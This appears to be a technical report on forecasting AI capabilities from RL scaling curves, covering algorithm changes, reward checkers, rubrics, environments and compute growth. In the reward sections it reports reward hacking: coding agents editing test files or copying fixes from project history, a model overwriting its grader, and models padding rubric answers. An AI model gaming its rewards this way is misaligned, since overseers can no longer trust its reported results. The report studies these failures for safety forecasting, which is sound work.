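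AISI also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the 32-step attack in six of 10 attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, that difference could be chance. But the newer version also finished a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in three of 10 attempts. A trend based on release dates doesn't capture gains between versions of the same model. A developer could detect such gains by running the cyber tests several times during training and plotting those scores, alongside the mathematics score, against RL compute.

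## How far can a change of algorithm move the curve?

A score curve describes only one training recipe, even when it tracks exactly the ability a safety team is worried about. If engineers change the loss function or fix a numerical error, the next run can follow a different curve that nobody could have predicted from the old one. In the first comparisons by Khatri and colleagues, one change to the arithmetic raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. On the illustrative curve used earlier, gaining the same nine points takes more than twelve times as much compute (100,000 GPU-hours instead of 8,000). If the fitted ceiling of 0.52 was right, no amount of compute would have brought the old recipe to 0.61.

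### A rounding error worth nine points

RL systems usually use one program, built for speed, to write the attempts and another to calculate the updates. In the standard runs by Khatri and colleagues, 64 of the 80 chips wrote attempts and 16 did the training. Both programs hold the same model, but *FP8-RL* (2026) explains that they differ in their number formats, their low-level code and how they divide work among chips. They therefore give slightly different probabilities to the same token.

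This matters because the training program compares the two probabilities. By the time it processes an attempt, the model may have moved on by several updates, so for each token it calculates

ρ = p_train / p_gen

where p_gen is the probability from the program that wrote the token and p_train is the probability from the training program. A ratio of 1.2 should mean that the updated model is 20% more likely to write that token, and the loss function uses the ratio to correct for the change. But rounding can push the ratio away from 1 even when the model has not changed at all.

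The last layer of the model is especially sensitive because it gives every possible token a score, and the token's probability depends on the exponential of that score. BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, can store values between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. If the two programs round the same score to neighboring steps, the token's odds differ by 13%, so a probability of 50% in one program is 53% in the other. The 32-bit format, FP32, has steps of about two millionths in that range. Khatri and colleagues used FP32 for the last layer in both programs, a fix they took from the Chinese developer MiniMax.

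Researchers still disagree about the underlying problem. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) attributes it to precision and reports that switching from BF16 to FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps, almost eliminated the mismatch and made training faster and more stable. But in *Beyond Precision* (2026), a run with FP16 collapsed much as the BF16 runs had. A schedule that reduced the size of the updates, triggered by the length of the model's answers, stabilized training. Because engineers disagree about why the existing fixes work, a forecaster can hardly list the likely future ones in advance.

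### Loss functions and faster training

Khatri and colleagues also compared three loss functions, which differ mainly in how they use the ratio ρ. DAPO limits how far one update can push each token, so a token from a correct attempt drops out of the update if its ratio is already above a limit such as 1.26. Tokens that the model is quickly learning to use are the most likely to reach this limit. CISPO caps each token's weight but keeps the token in the update. GSPO calculates one ratio for the whole answer instead of one for each token.

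CISPO and GSPO both reached much higher fitted ceilings than DAPO. CISPO did slightly better than GSPO late in training and, unlike GSPO, did not suddenly collapse. DAPO's ceiling also depended on the clipping limit, rising as Khatri and colleagues loosened it and then falling as they loosened it further. With CISPO, limits of 4, 5 and 8 gave similar results. Changing the limit can therefore invalidate a forecast for a DAPO run.

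Other choices mainly affected speed. In the older method, the system writes a batch of attempts, trains on it for several updates, and then writes the next batch. In PipelineRL, the system writes attempts continuously and switches to each new version of the model immediately, even in the middle of an answer. This wastes less time and keeps the attempts closer to what the current model would write. The two methods had similar fitted ceilings, but PipelineRL approached its ceiling much faster. How rewards were scaled within a batch made little difference to either speed or ceiling.

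A faster recipe still changes when a warning comes. Under the sigmoid law, going from half of the total gain to 90% of it takes 9^(1/B) times as much compute. When Khatri and colleagues compared CISPO and DAPO within their final recipe, B was 2.01 for CISPO and 1.77 for DAPO, so the factors were 3.0 and 3.5. If both runs had reached the halfway point together, DAPO would have needed 16% more compute to reach 90%.

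### Were the ceilings really different?

Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of the differences in ceiling disappeared.

| Choice | Effect when added to an early recipe | Effect of reversing it in ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 in the last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little change |
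| CISPO instead of DAPO | Much higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, slower training |
| Ignoring problems where all attempts pass or all fail | Higher ceiling | Ceiling within the 0.02 margin of error |
| PipelineRL | Similar ceiling, much faster training | Ceiling within the 0.02 margin of error |

One explanation is that the fixes overlap. Bad ratios harm CISPO less than DAPO, so removing most of them helps DAPO more. Khatri and colleagues favor a similar explanation. They kept FP32 because it gave large gains with DAPO-style losses and helped when they trained the larger Scout model with ScaleRL.

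The early ceilings may also have been wrong. Khatri and colleagues made most of the first comparisons with runs of only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, which leaves about 13 to 17 points per curve after their usual cutoff. As the two earlier illustrative curves showed, data from this part of a run can fit very different ceilings, so some runs may have been assigned a low ceiling when they were only improving slowly. The 0.02 margin of error does not cover this error because it comes from longer, more stable runs. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* lists loss design and numerical precision among the choices that mainly affect efficiency.

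The 16,000-hour runs are better evidence about the ceiling, but the nine-point gain still matters to a forecaster. A developer with a flawed recipe would have fitted a ceiling of 0.52 and might have concluded that a danger level of 0.58 was unreachable. The warning would have failed whether fixing the recipe raised the ceiling or the original fit had underestimated it.

The overlap also means that forecasters should not multiply together gains from separate papers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested a set of pretraining improvements one by one. The product of the separate gains predicted that the full set would make training 21.7 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 7.9 times.

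### Fixes that let a run continue

Some improvements matter because they keep a run from collapsing. The starting recipe collapsed after about 3,500 GPU-hours. CISPO alone doubled that limit, and all the chosen fixes together allowed the 100,000 GPU-hour run, which used nearly five more doublings of compute than the starting recipe could.

A developer's budget is therefore a poor guide to how much RL it can usefully do. If its recipe becomes unstable at 3,500 hours, a budget ten times larger adds little until someone fixes the instability. The developer can then use the rest of the budget immediately, so the safety team would see a long pause followed by rapid gains.

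Results on a small model do not establish whether a larger one will be stable. Scout, the larger model, was more stable than the 8-billion-parameter model in one respect, since the system had to cut off fewer than 2% of its answers. But when Scout's training with GSPO collapsed, restarting could not recover it.

### Changes that pay off only at large scale

An experiment that uses little compute can also make the wrong recipe look better. Khatri and colleagues compared their standard batch of 768 attempts with a batch of 2,048. The larger batch had a higher fitted ceiling, 0.645 instead of 0.610, but reached the midpoint of its curve at 10,909 GPU-hours instead of 2,542. The table shows the scores that the fitted curves imply if both runs start from 0.30.

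| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Standard batch | Large batch |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.518 | 0.353 |
| 16,000 | 0.601 | 0.527 |
| 38,000 | 0.608 | 0.608 |
| 100,000 | 0.610 | 0.637 |

The large batch is more than 16 points behind at 4,000 hours and still seven points behind at 16,000. A team that compared scores at either point would have rejected it. Allowing longer answers also slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues argue that fitted curves can identify such choices early, but this works only if the run is long enough to estimate the ceiling from the fit.

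In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) calls algorithms "scale-dependent" if their benefit grows with training compute. In Davidson's invented example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer that tested it only at the smaller scale would see a 10% gain and might not adopt it.

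Gundlach and colleagues define the benefit as a function f(C). If the old algorithm reaches some level of performance with compute C, the new one reaches it with C / f(C). When f is the same at every scale, a small test is enough to measure it. But suppose the loss falls as 1 / C^p with the old algorithm and as 1 / C^q with the new one, where q is larger. Then

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − p/q)

If p is 0.05 and q is 0.06, the benefit grows as the sixth root of compute. A thousandfold increase in compute multiplies it by 3.2, so a benefit of 1.1 in a pilot run becomes 3.5 in the full run.

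Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. In models with up to 29 million parameters, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. Most of the later refinements they tested had about the same effect at every scale. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, they attributed 88% of the gains they could account for (measured on a logarithmic scale) to the switch to Transformers and the better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced. This is a very long extrapolation from such small models, and it concerns pretraining. This report has no comparable accounting for RL, but the batch-size result shows that the effect of an RL recipe can also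 depend on scale.

Their work also shows how algorithmic progress can appear steady when no algorithm has improved. If developers keep using the same Transformer and only add compute, its advantage over the LSTM grows every year, but progress measured against the previous year's Transformer is zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress by assuming that it adds the same capability at every level of compute, and leaves a direct test of that assumption to future work.

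The size of the error depends on how long ago a developer measured the benefit. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would take 10^26 operations, so the new algorithms are 3.3 times as efficient at the 2026 level of compute, but only 2.5 times as efficient at the 2025 level. Davidson prefers the lower figure for estimating how fast AI could improve if compute stopped growing, but a safety team forecasting the 2026 model needs the higher one. Using 2.5 would understate progress by about 0.4 doublings of compute, whereas relying on a much smaller test, as in the mixture-of-experts example, would understate it by almost two doublings.

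### How often do algorithms improve?

The best recent evidence on the pace of change comes from Anthropic. METR's staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

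Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on METR's main measure, Anthropic's internal capability index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. If a dangerous ability was 12 months away at the old pace, it would be about 11 months away at 1.1 times that pace and four months away at 2.9 times. Protections that take seven months to build would be ready in time only in the first case.

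The index also reflects everything else that changes between models, including pretraining and data, so it cannot show how much RL algorithms contributed. METR saw more detailed evidence, including metrics on RL, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations each. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that this was far below outside estimates and that algorithmic progress had outpaced the growth in compute. The disclosure gives only an upper limit on compute, so it can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement. But an outsider who assumed that one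 of these models had used 4 × 10^26 operations would have overestimated its compute by more than a factor of four, and so underestimated how much of the progress came from better algorithms.

### Forecasting the average

A forecaster may not need to predict individual inventions. If many teams keep finding improvements, the average rate of progress could be steady even though each improvement is a surprise, much as an insurer can predict the number of house fires in a year without knowing which houses will burn. A developer could estimate how many doublings of compute its new algorithms have been worth each year and add that number to the doublings of compute it plans.

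This works better over years than over months. Suppose improvements worth two doublings each arrive at random, twice a year on average. Over three years they add an average of 12 doublings, with a standard deviation of about five. A single quarter adds one doubling on average but never exactly one, because it has a 61% chance of no improvement, a 30% chance of one improvement and a 9% chance of two or more. In the earlier example, a model was three doublings, or three months, from the danger level. One such improvement would cut that to a month.

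Progress would be smoother if it came from many small improvements, but Gundlach and colleagues found that a few large ones accounted for most of the gains in pretraining. In RL, a forecaster can treat an improvement that only speeds up training as extra compute, which moves the model further along the same sigmoid. This does not work for an improvement that raises the ceiling, because no amount of compute takes a curve with a ceiling of 0.52 to 0.61. Forecasting average progress would then require the ceilings of successive recipes, measured on the same tasks, and developers have not published these.

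The average rate of algorithmic progress can also depend on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as a result of growing investment in compute, so a slowdown in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. METR's finding that compute growth did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic suggests that this link can weaken when AI does more of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. With less compute, they might look for different algorithms.

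Past averages have already failed as forecasts in both pretraining and RL. The loss of OpenAI's base models began to fall seven times as fast in early 2026, as described earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates another acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, which brought heavier use of RL and more computation per answer. One of its four measures, based on programming tasks that allow only five submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, so the change in method altered the trend for only some abilities.

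Outsiders may notice such a change late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is hard to see from its public models alone, and that the well-known forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A developer can watch its own unreleased models, but it still needs several of them to distinguish a new rate of progress from one unusually good training recipe. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

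## What happens when the rewards or the environments change?

A developer can keep its algorithm and still make an old forecast useless by training on different tasks or grading them differently. The score on a curve is an average over one collection of n tasks, graded by one rule:

R(C) = [p1(C) + p2(C) + … + pn(C)] / n

Here p1(C) is the probability that the model's answer to the first task earns the reward after an amount C of RL compute, and the other terms are defined the same way for the other tasks. New tasks add terms to the average, and a new grading rule changes the terms already in it. The ceiling, midpoint and steepness were fitted to the old average.

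Suppose a model's average success rate has leveled off at 0.61, and its developer doubles the task collection by adding tasks that the model solves 20% of the time but could learn to solve 80% of the time. The average drops to 0.405, and its ceiling rises to 0.705. The old forecast of no further gains was right about the old tasks, but the average over the new collection can rise by 30 percentage points.

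Developers have to keep adding tasks because a fixed set runs out of problems the model can learn from. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time and gets 16 attempts, there is a 44% chance that all 16 pass and it learns nothing. At a 99% solve rate, the chance is 85%. At one checkpoint in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers earned full marks on 41.2% of the prompts. Wolfe describes recipes that discard such problems and keep sampling until the batch is full. At that checkpoint, filling a batch would take 1.7 times as many problems, so each step takes more compute as the model improves. A curve that flattens against compute may partly reflect a shortage of useful problems.

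Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter. Several wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. A developer that works this way keeps changing its collection of training tasks as the model improves.

### Answer checkers and unit tests

Answer checkers, such as the program that checked for 204 in the first example, make it possible to use RL on mathematics and short-answer science. They err mostly by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors. In mathematics, rule-based checkers accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, but on general science questions they accepted only 35% to 58%.

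If a checker accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of correct ones, then

measured score = f + (1 − f − m) × true score

One checker in the review rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. With that checker, a measured ceiling of 0.61 would mean a true ceiling of 0.68, so correcting the checker would raise the measured ceiling by seven points even if the model had not improved. A forecaster therefore has to regrade the old answers whenever the checker changes.

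Proof checkers such as Lean are stricter, but Gupta and Joshi note that Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

Unit tests make it possible to use RL on programming tasks, including repairs to real software. When the tests err, they usually do so by accepting wrong programs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded attempts from a set that developers had used to train a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the program passed its tests but behaved differently from the correct repair in a case that the task description covered.

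Coding agents can also get around the tests. Before *LEGO-RL* (2026) added defenses to its training system, agents looked up the repair in the project's saved history at rates of 4.6% to 20.5% and edited the test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%. In another 2.5% of cases, the grader applied the correct repair before running the tests, so the agent's work did not affect the result.

### Rubrics scored by another model

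Medical advice, essays and open-ended science questions have no single correct answer, so developers write a checklist for each question, called a rubric, and have another language model judge which items the answer satisfies. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medicine and science. On HealthBench, whose 5,000 clinical conversations come with physician-written rubrics, the model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's overall rating from 1 to 10. The gain on the science test GPQA-Diamond was up to 7%.

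The rubrics depended on expert knowledge. In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write them. The trained model scored 35.9% on HealthBench when the rubric writer could see a reference answer and 32.0% when it could not. A model trained on the judge's overall rating scored 23.9%.

Later experiments showed that a model's rubric score can rise while the quality of its answers falls. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and left out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Those criteria measured whether the answer made the right decision for the patient, for example by stating clearly that the patient needed emergency care. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost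 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

This happened largely because the reward added up fixed points for each checklist item, however hard the item was to satisfy. The model could miss the main decision and make up the points with easy extra advice. The researchers could see this incentive before any training. When they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases, naming one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. When they grouped the items and rewarded only complete groups with no serious failure, the trained model scored 35.0 on HealthBench and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, where it was still well below the untrained model.

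The same kind of training worked much better for writing. The score on WritingBench rose from 49.2 to 64.6, and two judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained model almost every time. A forecast based on the rubric score would therefore have predicted the direction of change correctly for writing but incorrectly for medical decisions.

The quality of the judge matters too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained one model with a weak judge and another with a strong one, then had three frontier models review the grades. In medicine, the share of newly credited items that all three reviewers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The HealthBench score of the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain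 by step 450, even though the reward from that judge kept rising. The other model's score was still improving at the end of training.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They took answers written with the rubric in view and compared the probability the model gave them when it could see the rubric with the probability it gave them when it could not. The gap between these probabilities closely tracked the reviewers' scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. But a strong judge did not solve the problem of an incomplete rubric. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who graded the whole answer without a rubric preferred the original model.

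### The peak in the true reward

A learned reward model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. It makes reinforcement learning possible on tasks such as summarizing and general assistance, where people can say which answer they prefer but can't easily write down why. The reward model becomes unreliable as training moves the model being trained towards answers unlike the ones people compared.

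*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in a synthetic setup, with a 6-billion-parameter reward model standing in for human judges. The researchers used its choices to train smaller proxy reward models, then trained language models to score highly on the proxies. They could also score outputs with the large model, so they knew the true reward at every stage.

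They measured the amount of training by the KL divergence, which is zero when the trained model gives the same probabilities to answers as the starting model and grows as the two move apart. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward after RL followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

where log is the natural logarithm, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The slope of this curve is α − β − β × log d. It reaches zero, and the true reward peaks, at

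d = exp(α/β − 1)

The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.4, and assumes the proxy score rises by one point for each unit of d. Gao and colleagues could not fit the proxy score well, but it eventually grew roughly linearly with d.

| d | KL divergence | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 8.0 | 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

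Whatever its constants, the formula returns to zero at 2.7 times the value of d at the peak. In the runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the formula held that far and every step used the same amount of compute, training with about 2.7 times the compute needed to reach the best true reward would bring the true reward back to its starting value, while the proxy reward kept rising steadily.

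The peak was fairly predictable in this setting. For RL, α could be held constant across proxy sizes while β changed smoothly, and models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. But fitting the constants requires the true reward, which developers usually lack.

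Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) added the amount of preference data to the scaling law in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the data limit the gain, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise it by only about 12%, and more training would not help. They tested the law by selecting or reweighting answers the model had already written, so it still needs to be tested in full RL runs.

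### Random errors and exploitable ones

When automatic checks make errors, the effect depends mainly on whether the model can learn to cause them. Random errors mostly slow training. In a simplified theory, learning speed is proportional to J = 1 − f − m, where f and m are the error shares defined earlier. If J is 0.5, the model needs twice as much compute to reach each score as it would without errors, so it reaches a danger level one doubling of compute later. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) points out that more compute does not help if J is zero or below.

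Experiments broadly support this tolerance. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, randomly corrupted the rewards of an 8-billion-parameter model learning to program. At error rates of up to 20%, its average score stayed within one percentage point of the score with clean rewards. But Gupta and Joshi cite a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, which gives a J of 0.4 and should only have slowed learning.

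Errors in the reward checker can ruin a training run if the model can exploit them. In one experiment in their review, the checker rewarded any answer that contained the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When the checker rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The loss in accuracy depended on how much reward the trick earned and how often the model used it before training. A developer can measure both in advance if it knows what to look for.

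Chance also affects the outcome. In another experiment in the review, a language model judged mathematics answers, and five of 10 runs that differed only in their random seed collapsed, mostly because the model being trained learned to submit empty answers. A margin of error based on a few successful runs would not account for this risk.

Many ordinary weaknesses in tests do much less damage. Zhang (2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*) trained small coding models on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a larger set of about a hundred. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. But the two versions of the main model finished only 0.2 points apart on new tasks, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training. A forecaster using the original tests would have set the curve too high but got its slope roughly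 right. The experiment covered models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters and 400 training steps, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs.

An agent with access to its grader can do much worse. In one case Gupta and Joshi describe, a model learned to overwrite the program that scored it. By the end, it cheated in 99.9% of attempts and truly solved 1.2% of the tasks.

A safety team cannot distinguish these cases from the reward curve alone. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the acceptance rate rose in all three settings tested. Correctness rose throughout in one, fell throughout in another, and began to fall only later in the third. The team therefore needs a second grader that never supplies the training reward. It should also expect the forecast to change when the reward is repaired, since progress on the real task may resume quickly once cheating is no longer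 rewarded. A model that has learned to defeat its grader may also have become better at getting around other computer controls, even as its true score on the assigned tasks fell.

### Where new environments come from

Developers buy many of their environments. More than 35 companies sell them, according to SemiAnalysis, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites, often for about $20,000 each, to train agents that use a browser. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Single tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000.

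In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. If Anthropic spent $1 billion on individual tasks alone, it could buy between 500,000 and 5 million. Barber and Denain also quote an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on compute to train on each task, so training on even 500,000 tasks would take $1.2 billion of compute. Task purchases could therefore be an early sign of a large increase in RL. They also show which abilities a developer intends to improve, often before training begins.

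Both money and quality control limit the number of tasks. The interviewees found it hard to add tasks without letting quality fall, because someone has to manage the task writers and check their work. They said the most important mark of quality is resistance to cheating, which takes many rounds of revision to achieve.

Language models can now write environments. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes one project that built more than 1,000 database-backed environments and another that built over 45,000 from public software projects. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one such method at about $4 per environment. It also estimates how useful synthetic data is compared with real data when a developer uses equal amounts of both, and how far synthetic data can outnumber real data before results fall 5% below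 those from real data alone.

| Synthetic data | Value relative to real data | Synthetic-to-real ratio at which results fall 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| Tasks | 0.54 | About 3 |
| Attempts | 0.34 | 1.4 |
| Attempts from self-play | 0.31 | 1.2 |

According to He and colleagues, synthetic environments have an advantage because they are programs. The computer that runs them enforces their rules at every step, so the model that wrote them cannot gradually drift into nonsense. He and colleagues see the same principle in the environments DeepSeek built for its V3.2 model. Synthetic tasks have a weaker outside check on their correctness, and attempts that a model generates from its existing tendencies can reinforce its mistakes.

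In self-play, a model learns by competing with copies of itself or by solving problems it wrote. This allows training in games, formal proofs and other domains where a program can decide who won or whether a solution works, and it supplies opponents that improve along with the model. If another language model decides instead, the model may only learn to get high scores from that judge. Zhang cites a study in which self-play raised a judge's scores, but sampling several answers from the model without self-play training and picking the one the judge scored highest raised them in the same way.

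### Diversity as a second forecasting variable

Two training runs with the same compute can reach very different success rates if they use different environments. He et al. trained an 8-billion-parameter model twice with the same compute and number of generated tokens. They changed only how they divided the data budget among environments, tasks and repeated attempts, and how detailed the rewards were. The success rates differed by 14 percentage points, but a forecast based on compute alone would have predicted the same rate for both runs.

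They then fitted a law with a separate term for each kind of data:

L = L∞ + a / E^0.41 + b / T^0.26 + c / N^0.11

L is the negative logarithm of the success rate, so lower is better, and L∞ is the part of L that more data cannot remove. E is the number of environments, T is the number of tasks, and N is the number of attempts at each pair of environment and task. The letters a, b and c are fitted constants. The full law also has a term for the interaction between environments and tasks. Doubling the environments cuts the environment term by 25%, doubling the tasks cuts the task term by 17%, and doubling the attempts cuts the attempt term by only 7%. With few environments, adding tasks brought almost no gain.

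The law held in one test beyond its fitted range. He and colleagues used results from 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models to choose the best mix for a 14-billion-parameter model at four times the largest compute budget used in the fit. They predicted a success rate of 51.7% and measured 51.3%. Spending the same budget mostly on repeated attempts gave 42.9%.

The number of environments is still a crude variable. In software engineering, 64 environments built from a single code repository gave an 18.0% success rate on unfamiliar repositories, while 64 built from eight repositories gave 26.1%. Changing only an environment's content, such as the problem posed, had little effect. Real variety can also run out. The best mix for the 14-billion-parameter model required 500 environments, but the generator could produce only 384 distinct structures. He and colleagues claim generality for the order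 of the three exponents but not for their exact values, so a developer would need to fit its own.

Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, fitted a law that links diversity to the ceiling. They trained 849 models to use software tools in simulated apps, and their equation for the score is

score = σ(c0 + c1 × log2(A × S × D)) × σ(b0 + b1 × log2 T)^v

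σ is a sigmoid that rises from 0 to 1. A is the number of apps, S the number of starting databases for each task, D the amount of distracting data in each database, and T the number of tasks per app. The first factor is the ceiling, and the second is the share of it that the model reaches. Adding tasks to the same apps therefore brings the model closer to the ceiling, which only greater variety or complexity can raise.

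Szot and colleagues fitted the law to the smaller runs and tested it on runs with up to 16 times as much compute. The average error was 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.171 for a law that used only the number of tasks. Models trained on eight apps did best with 64 to 512 tasks in total, but 64 apps were clearly better from 4,096 tasks onward, so a small pilot would have led to the wrong choice of how many apps to use. However, the models were trained to imitate successful attempts by a stronger model, because RL would have cost too much. Whether the ceiling responds to variety in the same way under RL remains untested.

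Such laws are new, and in November 2025 the survey *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025) still called the subject "underexplored". Diversity is a promising second variable alongside compute, because a developer can measure it before a run starts and it explains differences that compute cannot. An outside forecaster would need developers to disclose how many distinct environments they use and in which fields.

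The value of that disclosure also depends on how well models generalize. In an interview with Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described a possible future where models excel only at what people put into a benchmark or an environment. In that case, a list of training environments would be close to a list of coming abilities. Millidge thinks this is unlikely because RL already produces some broader generalization. A dangerous ability could therefore improve even if no listed environment trains it directly.

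## How much more compute can be added, in training and in use?

A forecaster who knows how a score responds to RL compute still needs to know how fast that compute will grow. The earlier example of a model three months from a danger level assumed that its developer doubled RL compute every month. After training ends, users can also raise many models' scores by giving them more compute to work on a task for longer.

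### What developers have spent on RL

Few developers publish their RL compute. Apart from DeepSeek's figure for R1-Zero, most known amounts are estimates by Epoch AI or companies' own comparisons.

| Model | RL compute | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 10^20 operations | Under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | About 10^23 operations | Under 1% |
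| R1-Zero (DeepSeek) | 100,000 GPU-hours | 3.75% |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | About 6 × 10^23 operations | About 20% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Unknown | About equal |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | Unknown | More than 100% |

R1's share is five times R1-Zero's, a difference of more than two doublings. These were separate runs, and the R1 figure relies on an outside estimate that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens in training, so some of the difference may be error.

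Microsoft and Nvidia got strong benchmark scores with very little RL because they first trained their models to imitate reasoning written by other companies' models. A small RL budget is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks capability.

RL's share of training compute rose quickly in 2025. In June, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on RL as generally small next to pretraining. In July, a chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 suggested the two were about equal. The only comparable figure for 2026 is second-hand. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes coding tools, disclosed using more compute on RL for Composer 1.5 than on pretraining its base model, after a twentyfold increase in RL on the same base. Without knowing the base model's size, we can't convert that ratio into an amount of compute. *Pushing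 Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) gives less precise evidence of the same growth, reporting that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming too expensive for most research groups, much as pretraining did around the start of 2023.

### A one-time catch-up

In May 2025, Epoch AI argued that RL compute could not keep growing as it had between o1 and o3, which was tenfold in about four months. That pace is a thousandfold a year, while the total compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. RL can outgrow the total only while it is a small part of it. If RL compute is smaller than the largest training runs by a factor g, it catches up after

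T = log g / log(1,000 / 4) years

If o1 used as much RL compute as R1, and o3 used ten times as much, then o3 used 6 × 10^24 operations. The largest training runs of the time used more than 10^26, at least 17 times as much. If RL compute grew tenfold every five months, it would reach that level in about six months, or in 15 months if it started at a thousandth of the largest runs. After that, it could grow only about fourfold a year, doubling every six months.

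A model three doublings from a danger level would reach it in under four months during the catch-up and in 18 months afterwards. Protections that take seven months to build would be ready in time only after the catch-up.

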